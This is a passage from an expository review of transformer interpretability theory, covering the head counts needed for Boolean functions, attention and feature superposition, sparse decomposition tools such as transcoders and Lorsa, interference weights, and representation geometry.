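With one head, the total is a fraction. The denominator is the softmax sum, which is always positive, so only the sign of the numerator matters. The numerator has one term for each token:

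$$N(x_1,x_2)=a+f(x_1)+g(x_2),$$

where $a$ comes from the "?", $f$ depends only on the first bit and $g$ only on the second. Whatever these functions are,

$$N(0,0)+N(1,1)=N(0,1)+N(1,0),$$

because both sides equal $2a+f(0)+f(1)+g(0)+g(1)$. For XOR, the left side must be zero or negative and the right side must be positive, so one head cannot compute it.

Two heads can do this if head A gives a 1 nine times as much attention as a 0 and head B gives a 0 nine times as much attention as a 1. In both heads, a 1 has the value 1, a 0 has the value 0, and the "?" gets negligible attention.

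| Input | Head A | Head B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Head A approximates "at least one bit is 1" and head B approximates "both bits are 1". A's output minus B's is above ½ only when XOR is 1. Because attention weights sum to one, subtracting ½ from every value in head A lowers its output by ½, which moves the threshold to zero.

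### How many heads a function needs

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) extends this argument to parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd. It proves that $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$. Multiplying out the $k$ denominators turns the layer's decision into a sum of terms that each depend on at most $k$ bits, so each term leaves out at least one of the $k+1$ bits. Flipping that bit leaves the term unchanged but reverses the correct answer. Suppose we add up the decision over all inputs, with a plus sign where the number of ones is odd and a minus sign where it is even. Every term then cancels and the total is zero, but it would be positive if the layer computed parity.

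Here, unlike in the lower bound for single-layer induction, no increase in embedding width or precision can make up for missing heads. The same argument shows that $k$ heads cannot follow a chain of $k+1$ induction steps.

Most functions need far more heads than parity does. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions that map $n$ bits to one bit. What a layer with $k$ heads computes depends on a number of parameters proportional to $kn$, and Rajaraman and colleagues show that these can produce at most $2^{ckn^2}$ different functions for some constant $c$. Almost all functions therefore need a number of heads at least proportional to

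$$\frac{2^n}{n^2}.$$

Ignoring the unknown constant, this is about 2,600 heads for 20 bits and 1.2 million for 30. The bound is close to the most any function needs, since $2^n$ heads are always enough. Each head detects whether all the bits in one particular set are 1, and a weighted sum of these detectors can reproduce any function.

The result says little about how many heads a language model needs. It comes from counting, and almost all functions of $n$ bits have no pattern that a shorter computation could use. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether any natural function needs exponentially many heads. Their layer also has no MLP. With one, a single head can solve XOR by attending equally to both bits. Its output $h$ is then 0, ½ or 1, and two ReLU units turn it into the right answer:

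$$2\,\text{ReLU}(h)-4\,\text{ReLU}(h-\tfrac12).$$

An MLP can thus make up for a missing head, at least in this small case.

### The cost of making the MLP do it

*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) examines how large the MLP must be for tasks whose output depends on $D$ separate features of a sequence. Each feature is the smallest value that some function takes over a large set of positions. For example, adding the largest and smallest numbers in a list is a task with $D=2$. The paper calls $D$ the task's intrinsic dimension.

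With $D$ heads, each head can find one feature. In the example, one head attends almost entirely to the largest number and the other to the smallest, so the MLP only has to add two numbers. With fewer heads, the MLP has to recover the features from averages that mix them. If the layer has $s<D$ heads of size $n$ and the sequence has length $T$, the number of parameters needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$ grows at least as fast as

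$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{k}},\qquad k=\frac{T/4-s-D+1}{(n+1)s+1}-1.$$

For one head of size 2, two features and 400 positions, $k$ is 23.5, so halving the permitted error multiplies the lower bound by about 12 million.

The proof finds a feature whose decisive tokens no head focuses on. It then constructs two sequences that the attention layer maps to almost the same vector, although the correct outputs differ by at least $3\epsilon$. The MLP therefore has to turn a tiny difference in its input into a much larger difference in its output. Yu and colleagues limit the magnitude of every weight to at most one, so the MLP needs a huge number of units to do this. With larger weights, a smaller MLP could amplify the difference just as much.

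The theorem also assumes a single layer without normalisation, and features whose minima lie at different points. A single head wide enough to give every token its own entries can copy the whole sequence, and the MLP then needs far fewer parameters. Even at ordinary widths, the exponent can be negative, in which case the bound rules nothing out. For a layer with Llama-3.1 8B's 32 heads of size 128 and a task with 33 features, the exponent is positive only for sequences longer than about 17,000 tokens.

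Yu and colleagues tested the prediction on a task with a known $D$ of 4, where the output was the sum of four maxima. With fewer than four heads, the error rose with sequence length. At four heads, the error no longer depended on length and fell to around a millionth of the variance in the outputs. They saw a similar change when they kept the layer's total width at about 32, so the extra parameters that come with more heads were not the only cause.

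Yu and colleagues' experiments on real data are less conclusive. In a two-layer text retrieval model, accuracy stopped depending on the number of candidate passages once there were about 12 heads per layer. In a four-layer image classifier, a similar change occurred at about 10. But the head size was fixed, so every extra head also made the model wider, and they estimated $D$ only from the same curves that were supposed to confirm the theory. For deeper models, they conjecture that the number of layers times the number of heads per layer must be at least $D$. A two-layer test on synthetic data was consistent with this.

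### Many small heads

Several heads can be useful even when each token needs to attend to only one other token. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) asks how many of these pairings a layer's queries and keys can store. Suppose each of $m$ items must attend to one particular partner whenever that partner is in the text. The limited resource is the total key dimension, $D_K$, the number of heads times the key dimension of each head.

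If the embeddings have fewer dimensions than there are items, the items' vectors must overlap. A query for one item then picks up small false matches from the other relations stored in the same head. The more relations a head stores, the more these add up. Adler's solution divides the items among $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the embedding, so that each head handles only $d_{\text{model}}$ of them. The totals needed with many heads and with one, apart from constants, are

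$$D_K^{\text{many}}\sim\frac{m}{d_{\text{model}}}\log m,\qquad D_K^{\text{one}}\sim\Big(\frac{m}{d_{\text{model}}}\Big)^2\log m.$$

With eight times as many items as dimensions, a single head of this design needs about eight times the budget.

Adler proves that the first total is close to the minimum for any arrangement of heads. The second applies only to this way of storing relations, and a differently designed single head might need less. Both totals are for a simplified layer that uses only the highest score from any head. When each head applies softmax and the layer adds up the results, Adler's many-head design needs a further factor of $\log m$. Experiments support the general idea. When Adler trained the query and key matrices on up to 512 items, the smallest sufficient budget was close to 1.19 times the first formula, and the best heads were small, with a median size of 11. Several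 heads also outperformed one when Adler added softmax, and in a complete one-layer transformer with GPT-2's token embeddings.

A language model does more than store pairs, and the models Sun and colleagues trained predicted less well when the same total dimension was split into many very small heads. Interference between relations is a reason to have several heads, but below some head size the harm from splitting further evidently outweighs the benefit.

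### A toy model and its correction

Attention superposition extends the idea of superposition from features to heads. A network spreads one attention computation over several heads, and each of those heads also takes part in other computations. Two heads that together perform only one task are therefore not in superposition.

The first proposed example of computation shared between heads was a one-layer toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. The model had to learn several skip-trigrams, which are patterns such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" where an earlier token and the current token together determine the next one. All the patterns began with the same token, so no single head could learn more than one without errors. When there were more patterns than heads, the trained model spread each pattern over at least two heads. Anthropic interpreted this as superposition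 and warned against interpreting a single head in isolation.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) corrected this account. Two heads are enough for a large number of such patterns, with no error at all. One head attends to the current token and raises the logit of its completion, as if "keep" had already occurred. The other attends to "keep" if it is there, and adds nothing. If "keep" is absent, this head attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of what the first head wrote. With 5 as an arbitrary size for the change in the logit, the result is:

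| Text so far | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" | +5 for "mind" | 0 | +5 for "mind" |
| "… in", without "keep" | +5 for "mind" | −5 for "mind" | 0 |
| "keep … at" | +5 for "bay" | 0 | +5 for "bay" |
| "… at", without "keep" | +5 for "bay" | −5 for "bay" | 0 |

In effect, the model needs a copying head and a negative copying head that turns off when "keep" appears. Both heads read the completion from the current token, so adding more completions requires no more heads. Superposition seemed necessary only because Anthropic counted each skip-trigram as a separate computation.

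Anthropic reports that each head in the trained models took a subset of the patterns instead of one of the two roles. The team was no longer certain that superposition was the best description of the example. This means that a lack of heads did not force the heads to share computations, though they may still have done so.

For a later toy model on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers generated five random attention computations, each with its own head, and trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce their combined output. The computations were sparse, so each was active only occasionally. The solutions had a geometry much like that of features in superposition. This result shows that attention superposition can occur when there are more computations than heads. It also occurs in the regression model, which has two tasks and three heads. Neither model shows how often language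 models have more computations than heads.

### Binding a feature to one head

To look for attention superposition in a language model, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), built a tool called a multi-token transcoder. It imitates one attention layer using a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The imitation has three steps:

1. At each source position, an encoder calculates from the residual stream how active each feature is.
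2. The transcoder moves each feature's activity to later positions. Every feature has its own attention pattern, which is a weighted combination of the patterns of the layer's real heads.
3. At each destination, a decoder turns the activity that arrives into a vector, and the sum of these vectors should match the layer's output.

The weights in the second step show which heads a feature uses. If each computation belonged to one head, restricting every feature to a single head should do little harm. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version restricted in this way. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected apparently unrelated tokens.

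Jermyn and colleagues present the work as preliminary and describe this result as a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. The unrestricted version can always choose a single head, so it had to do at least as well, and only the size of the gap is evidence. But combining heads also allows negative attention weights. Many of the features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which a single softmax head cannot do. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the need for negative weights, whether or not the heads involved have other tasks.

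They also looked for representations spread across layers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to write a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained one on the value vectors of layer 4, one on those of layer 10, and one on both layers together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features in total to reach the same error. They consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

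However, both layers read from the same residual stream. If the current token is a surname, its value vectors in layers 4 and 10 may both reflect that fact, and a joint dictionary can record it once instead of twice. Recording it once shows that the two layers carry overlapping information, but they could still use that information for separate purposes.

### Dividing heads into smaller units

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of much smaller heads. Each small head reads one direction at a source and writes one direction at the destination, and only the most active heads contribute to the output. The version trained for Pythia-160M has about 6,000 small heads per layer, compared with the model's original 12, and keeps 64 active at each token.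 Some of the small heads are more specialised forms of known head types, such as one that performs induction only for the word "you".

They then estimated how much each original head contributes to each unit, and counted how many heads it takes to account for more than 90% of the unit. The main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, but the appendix it refers to has a higher figure:

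| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | About a half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

On this count, about half of the units are spread over more than one head. The lower figure may refer only to units that need three or more heads. The count also depends on the threshold. Even a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 15% from another counts as spread over two.

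The definition also says that one head takes part in several computations. The evidence for this comes mainly from earlier work that He, Wang and colleagues cite. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also help with copying, acronyms and comparing numbers. Another study tried to interpret the heads in a GPT-2 model and failed for more than 90% of them. This could be because most heads mix several computations, or because most do something researchers have not yet recognised.

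In one of Lorsa's control experiments, the researchers fixed the units' QK circuits to copies of the original ones, so each unit in effect had to use the attention pattern of a single head. Lorsa left 12.4% of the variance unexplained with these fixed copies, compared with 11.2% when training could adjust them. This penalty looks much smaller than the one for transcoders, but the two results may be compatible. The transcoder result measures how many more features are needed to reach the same error, and a small improvement in error can require many more features.

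### Reasons for sharing other than scarcity

Heads may share a computation because several of them have learned the same thing. In Lorsa, two induction heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M contribute almost equally to the "you" unit, which could equally be superposition or duplication. Adler cites several studies in which researchers removed many heads from trained models with little loss, and notes that this fits models with more capacity than they use. Duplication may also help, since averaging over several heads reduces noise. In the four-head regression model, two negative heads divided one job while a fourth head had shrunk to almost nothing, so training can spread a computation over several heads when there is a spare one.

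Some of the apparent sharing may also be an artifact of the tools used to detect it. Lorsa leaves about 11% of the variance unexplained, and most of its units are never active. A method that must reconstruct a layer from a limited number of active units may merge two computations that often occur together. The merged unit will then seem to be spread over two heads, even if each computation has its own head. Running the same tools on models whose heads are known not to share computations would show how often this happens.

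Both tools are also better at describing what heads move than what determines where they attend. Multi-token transcoders take the original heads' attention patterns as given. Lorsa learns its own patterns, but groups of 64 units in Pythia-160M share one QK circuit, and performance dropped sharply when He, Wang and colleagues made these circuits smaller than the original ones. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to split the QK circuits into simple features, but could not reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of features. If the computation of where to attend can't be divided as finely as the information that heads move, counting units by what they move overstates the number of separate attention computations.

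A more basic possibility is that the individual head is the wrong unit. In the Mess3 and regression models, the two opposed heads carry out one computation that a single softmax head cannot. A tool that looks for units would find one unit spread over two heads, because of softmax's constraints on the sign or sum of the attention weights and not because of a shortage of heads. Groups of heads may also work together regularly. Jermyn and colleagues found that many induction features use nearly the same combination of heads, as we would expect if the combination is the component and the boundaries between its heads have little meaning.

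### Testing whether scarcity is the cause

The explanations imply different effects of adding heads. If scarcity causes sharing, extra heads should let computations separate, and the fraction of units spread over several heads should fall. If duplication causes it, extra heads should leave sharing unchanged or increase it. If a computation needs opposite signs, it should stay on two heads no matter how many the model has.

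A convincing test would train models with different numbers of heads on the same data, with several random seeds for each. One series would keep the total width fixed, as in the control experiment by Yu and colleagues, because wider models have more capacity overall. But at fixed width, adding heads makes each one smaller, and a computation may then need several heads because one is too narrow for it. A second series would therefore keep the head size fixed. If sharing fell in both series as the number of heads rose, neither model width nor head size could easily explain the drop.

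Ablation could also help distinguish duplicated heads from heads in superposition. Removing a duplicated head should do little damage, because its copy remains. Removing a head in superposition should slightly damage several unrelated computations, and it should affect fewer of them in models with more heads.

The regression models come closest to such a test. The two tasks shared all the heads in the three-head model, but each had its own pair in the four-head model. The researchers knew how many computations the model had to perform and could read each head's role from its weights. In a language model, the number of computations is unknown, and neither the transcoder study nor Lorsa measured how sharing changes with the number of heads.

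## The width of the residual stream and superposition of features

The width of the residual stream limits what a transformer's layers can share. A feature is a property of the text that the network represents, such as "this is French" or "this names a month". A stream with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. A network with more than $m$ features to represent can give the $m$ most useful ones a dimension each and drop the rest, so this limit does not force it into superposition.

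### Dropping features or sharing dimensions

The standard toy model of this choice comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input $x$ lists the values of $n$ features. The model compresses them into $m<n$ numbers, $h=Wx$, and then tries to recover them:

$$x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx+b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. If two directions overlap, each feature leaks into the other's output in proportion to the directions' dot product, which is called interference. The loss is the squared error weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input.

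Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

The first term falls when the model stores more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. In this linear version, it never pays to store more than $m$ features. With the ReLU, if a single feature is present with value 1, the second term becomes

$$\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2,$$

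so negative overlaps cost nothing. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions:

| Sparsity | What the trained model stores |
|---|---|
| None | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two opposite pairs |
| 90% | All five features, as a pentagon |

The width is the same in all three rows, so the data decide whether superposition occurs.

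*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A model that stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second has an average error of $p$. If the model instead stores the first as $+1$ and the second as $-1$, ReLU recovers either feature when it is present alone, but the two cancel when both are present. This causes two errors with probability $p^2$, for an average error of $2p^2$, so sharing the dimension is better when $p<\tfrac12$.

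The threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I<1$, dropping the second gives a loss of $Ip$ and sharing gives a loss of $(1+I)p^2$, so sharing is better when $p<I/(1+I)$. For a second feature with a tenth of the first one's importance, $p$ has to be below about 9%. In the trained models, the changes between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension were similarly sharp.

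In the same example, a linear decoder can explain at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder explains nearly all of it when they are rare. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is missing from the stream.

### The pentagon

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31. Directions that are not neighbours are 144° apart and have a cosine of −0.81. With directions of length 1 and no bias, the outputs for the five features are:

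| Features present | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) | (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31) |
| 1 and 2 | (1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5) | (1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5) | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0) |

In the first row, the ReLU removes the two large negative values and leaves two small positive ones. A negative bias can remove those as well. If the squared length of each direction is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the output is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). But this also shrinks weaker signals, so a feature with a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

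The last row is a failure because the strongest output belongs to feature 2, which is absent. Sparsity makes this error rare but does not fix it. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, two or more appear together in only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present in half of them.

### How small the overlaps can be

For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the Welch bound says that the largest overlap is at least

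$$\max_{i\ne j}|W_i\cdot W_j|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9{,}000}{1{,}000\times 9{,}999}}\approx 0.03.$$

Random directions come close to this. Their typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or 0.032, although the largest overlap among the 50 million pairs would be about 0.18.

Even overlaps of 0.03 add up, because a single active feature leaks into 9,999 other outputs. The squares of these leaks sum to about 9, compared with 1 for the feature itself, so a decoder that kept them all would do badly. A decoder with a threshold can discard them as long as few features are active at once. With 20 active features and overlaps of random sign, the interference at an absent feature's output is typically about 0.13, which is easy to tell from 1. If all 20 overlaps had the same sign, it would be 0.6.

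The width required depends much more on how many features are active together than on how many there are in total. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to read every combination of $k$ active features accurately, the width must grow roughly in proportion to $k^2$, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. A decoder that searches for the fewest features that can explain $h$ needs a width roughly proportional to $k$. A transformer block begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it cannot do this search in one step.

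### Features that occur together

So far the features have been independent, but features in real text are often correlated, as when "Christmas" appears near "December". Elhage and colleagues found that features that always occur together take perpendicular directions if there is room, lie side by side if there is not, and merge into one direction when there is even less room. Features that never occur together tend to take opposite directions, where the ReLU removes their interference. The best arrangement also depends on how often each feature occurs. When one feature in the pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and stored the other four as two opposite pairs.

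Interference between correlated features can be useful. Suppose two words always appear together, and the model represents both with the same vector, whose squared length is ½. Each word then contributes ½ to its own output and ½ to the other's, so both outputs are correctly 1. The squared lengths for the two words add up to 1, whereas storing them in separate directions would require a total of 2.

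*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in the toy model trained on Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. The model could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but in real passages the model explained more than half of the word's variance. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contained "Beatles". In similar passages without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

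In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often the months appear together. The arrangement also depended on width. In a smaller test with twelve features whose correlations formed a circle, the ReLU model reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and arranged the features in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own.

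Weight decay favours helpful interference because it penalises long vectors. Storing $n$ independent features takes a total squared length of about $n$, while storing only the $m$ strongest patterns of correlation takes $m$. Prieto and colleagues saw words with related meanings form clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the team added weight decay.

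Weight decay had a different effect in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), where it made the model drop features. The features were independent, so when one feature's vector was shortened, the others could not compensate. The same optimiser setting can thus reduce the number of stored features in one dataset and increase their overlap in another.

### Width and loss

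Liu and colleagues used the toy model to ask how the loss should fall as a network gets wider. They trained models with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and controlled superposition by either shrinking the feature vectors or pushing them towards length 1.

With little superposition, the loss came mainly from the features the model dropped. If the $i$-th most common feature has frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss ideally falls with the width $m$ as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha=1.2$, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%. With strong superposition, the model stored every feature, and the loss came from interference. The average squared overlap between features is about $1/m$, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss for a wide range of frequencies.

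They then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. They also fitted the loss with

$$L=\frac{C}{m^{a}}+L_0,$$

where $L_0$ covers whatever does not depend on model size, and found $a=0.91\pm0.04$, close to the toy model's exponent of 1.

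The toy experiments are good evidence that superposition can produce this scaling, because they changed the amount of superposition directly. The evidence from language models is weaker. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$, so the overlaps would look much the same if training had hardly arranged the rows. The wider models were also generally deeper, and Liu and colleagues accept that part of the loss comes from processing in the layers. A series of models that differed only in width would separate the effect of width from the effect of that processing.

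Some models do not separate their tokens well. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) measured the similarity between token embeddings in dozens of open models. In one group, mostly wider models, similarities clustered tightly around zero, much as they do before training. In the second group, the average similarity was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all models in the second group use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this design choice may matter as well as width, though a few models do not fit the pattern.

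### Interference weights

If features overlap in the stream, so do the connections between them. The virtual weight between any two features is the direct effect of the first on the second through the stream. In a narrow stream, these weights cannot all vary independently, so some will be large even though the connection is useless or harmful. Researchers call these interference weights.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrated interference weights in a model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The model only had to copy each feature to its own output, so it needed 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights, and the other 9,900 should have been zero. In two models trained from different random seeds, the needed weights were all clearly positive, while the others were unrelated between the models. In a harder toy task, with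 128 features in 16 dimensions, some interference weights were as large as real ones, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The model had a residual stream of width 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, about 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a sparse approximation of the MLP with 4,096 features, and wrote out the model's virtual weights, about 331 million in all, between tokens, positions, features and logits.

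For example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any next token supports "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can therefore only make predictions worse. It does little damage because contributions from other parts of the model outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues then ranked all virtual weights by how much each one affects the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by about 0.01, or a 1% increase in perplexity. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Ranking the weights by size instead worked much worse. The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the ranking.

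Pruning still did not leave a circuit small enough for a person to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% reduced the loss on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The team estimates that keeping 2.4% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, but that is about eight million weights for a one-layer model. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that a better choice would need fewer connections.

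The "utions" weight clearly harms the model, but it is less clear how much of the interference comes from the narrow stream. Training loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some harmful weights. Training the same model at several widths would show how much the interference depends on width.

### Storing features and computing with them

A layer can store two features without computing whether both are present. If only a few features are active at once, a width proportional to $\log n$ is enough to store $n$ of them, but Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing new features can require exponentially more width.

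Their proof counts the possible tasks. Suppose a network design must be able to produce any ordering of $n$ different outputs, each of which is the AND of two inputs. There are $n!$ orderings, so the weights must contain at least $\log_2 n!$ bits, which grows as $n\log n$. For 1,000 outputs, this is about 8,530 bits. A layer of width $m$ has about $m^2$ weights, so with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight,

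$$m=\Omega\big(\sqrt{n\log n}\big).$$

Equivalently, $m$ neurons can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ features. The limit applies to a design that must handle every task in the family. A single task with a regular pattern may need far fewer neurons.

The AND of every pair of inputs is such a task. Hänni and colleagues, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and give it a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two of its inputs are active. To read the AND of A and B, they average all the neurons connected to both. Some of these also respond to A together with another input, C, but few of them are connected to C, so the average stays low. The best results in Shi and colleagues' survey are:

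| Task | Sufficient width, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Store $n$ features, few active at once | $\log n$ |
| Every pairwise AND of $n$ inputs in superposition, few active at once | $\sqrt n$, times log factors |
| Any chosen list of $n$ pairwise ANDs, at most two inputs active | $\sqrt n$, times log factors |
| A logic circuit of width $n$ with many layers, on almost all inputs | $n^{2/3}$, times log factors |

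$n$ counts inputs in the second row and outputs in the third. 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, so computing all of them takes far less width per output than computing an arbitrary list. The proof for the last row is still a sketch. The log factors can be enormous. In a version of the pairwise construction where each input has its own dimension, the width is proportional to $(\log n)^8$, and $(\log n)^8$ is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

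These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute about a network trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues concluded that the network was computing in superposition because it had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the network's fixed random embedding had mixed the features in the target, and that its advantage in loss disappeared without the mixing.

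On the unmixed task, a network trained with squared error handled half of the features and dropped the others. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raised the error to the fourth power, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and used each neuron for ten to twelve features. As with storage, the mechanism depended on more than the shortage of neurons, since the loss function determined whether the network shared neurons or dropped features.

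### Features that are not single directions

All these counts assume that a feature is one direction, present to varying degrees. Some concepts don't fit this description. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days, ages, temperatures and colours, and found that each concept's values lay along a smooth curve or surface. Moving the activations gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

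*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a language model that tracks the number of characters in a line to predict line breaks. It represents the count as a point on a curve that winds through a few dimensions, and many attention heads each contribute part of the curvature. The paper notes that a list of discrete features can sometimes describe the same computation equally well.

How much superposition there seems to be depends on how the features are described. Twelve months on a circle can be described as twelve features in two dimensions, or as one position in the year with two coordinates, in which case no directions need to overlap. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. It does for the months in their Wikipedia model, but not for the circles in networks that do modular addition, because no number appears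 with any other more often than chance. Accuracy was 94% when the team kept only the sine and cosine coordinates that such a network uses to calculate, and 3% when they removed those coordinates.

Sparse autoencoders can hide this difference because they describe everything as a list of directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that the autoencoders often split a curve among many directions, each active over a small part of it, so a dictionary can contain far more directions than there are concepts. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), which finds such shapes for time and space in Llama 2 7B, treats them as compatible with superposition. Bhalla and colleagues adapt the definition accordingly, so that superposition occurs when the numbers of dimensions each concept needs add up to more than the width of the stream.

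## Can a mechanism be predicted before training?

A prediction about a trained network may concern what information the network represents, the geometry of that information, the algorithm that computes it, or the components that carry out each step. Predicting one of these correctly does not guarantee predicting the others. For example, belief geometry appears in both recurrent networks and transformers, so predicting the geometry does not identify the algorithm.

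Evidence for a theory is also weaker if researchers adjusted the theory to fit networks they had already examined than if they predicted a number in advance. Papers usually present theory before experiments, whichever came first, so the order of presentation doesn't show whether a prediction was made in advance. The most convincing predictions are therefore specific numbers that differ greatly from those a rival theory gives.

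### Separate subspaces for separate processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) made a prediction of this kind in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five small random processes side by side, three with three possible outputs each and two with four. Every combination of outputs got its own token, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus a start token. Nothing in the data labels a token such as number 217 as a combination of five separate outputs.

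Three numbers describe what is known about each process, and two of them are free to vary. A network could track all five processes jointly, which takes $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, or separately, which takes $5\times2=10$. Tracking them separately loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the tokens are known, the state of one process gives no further information about the others. The theory also predicts that the five two-dimensional subspaces are perpendicular to one another.

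In a four-layer transformer of width 120, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the activations fell from about 100 to 11 during training. By the same measure, the separate representation needs 10 dimensions and the joint one needs 135. The subspaces had 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so they were nearly perpendicular. A stream of width 120 is too narrow to hold the joint representation, so this network alone could not show whether training favors the separate one. But networks of width 480, which could hold either, gave similar results.

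To make the separate representation less accurate, the team replaced some tokens with random ones. A random token misleads an observer about all five processes at once, so the observer's beliefs about them become correlated, and tracking each process separately loses information. At every noise level tested, the networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. Training therefore favours the separate representation early on, even when another would eventually predict better.

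Recurrent networks also learned something closer to the separate representation than to the joint one, so attention does not fully explain this preference. In other tasks, architecture matters more. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers and recurrent networks trained to predict a random walk that must reach a given endpoint on time. Both reached the lowest possible loss. In the transformers, the residual stream after the first attention block contained the walker's position and the time, in nearly the same arrangement whatever the endpoints and obstacles. The MLP then converted this into a prediction of the next move. The recurrent networks had to track the same information but had no separate stage for it. From the data alone, one could predict what both kinds of network would represent, but not how they would organise it.

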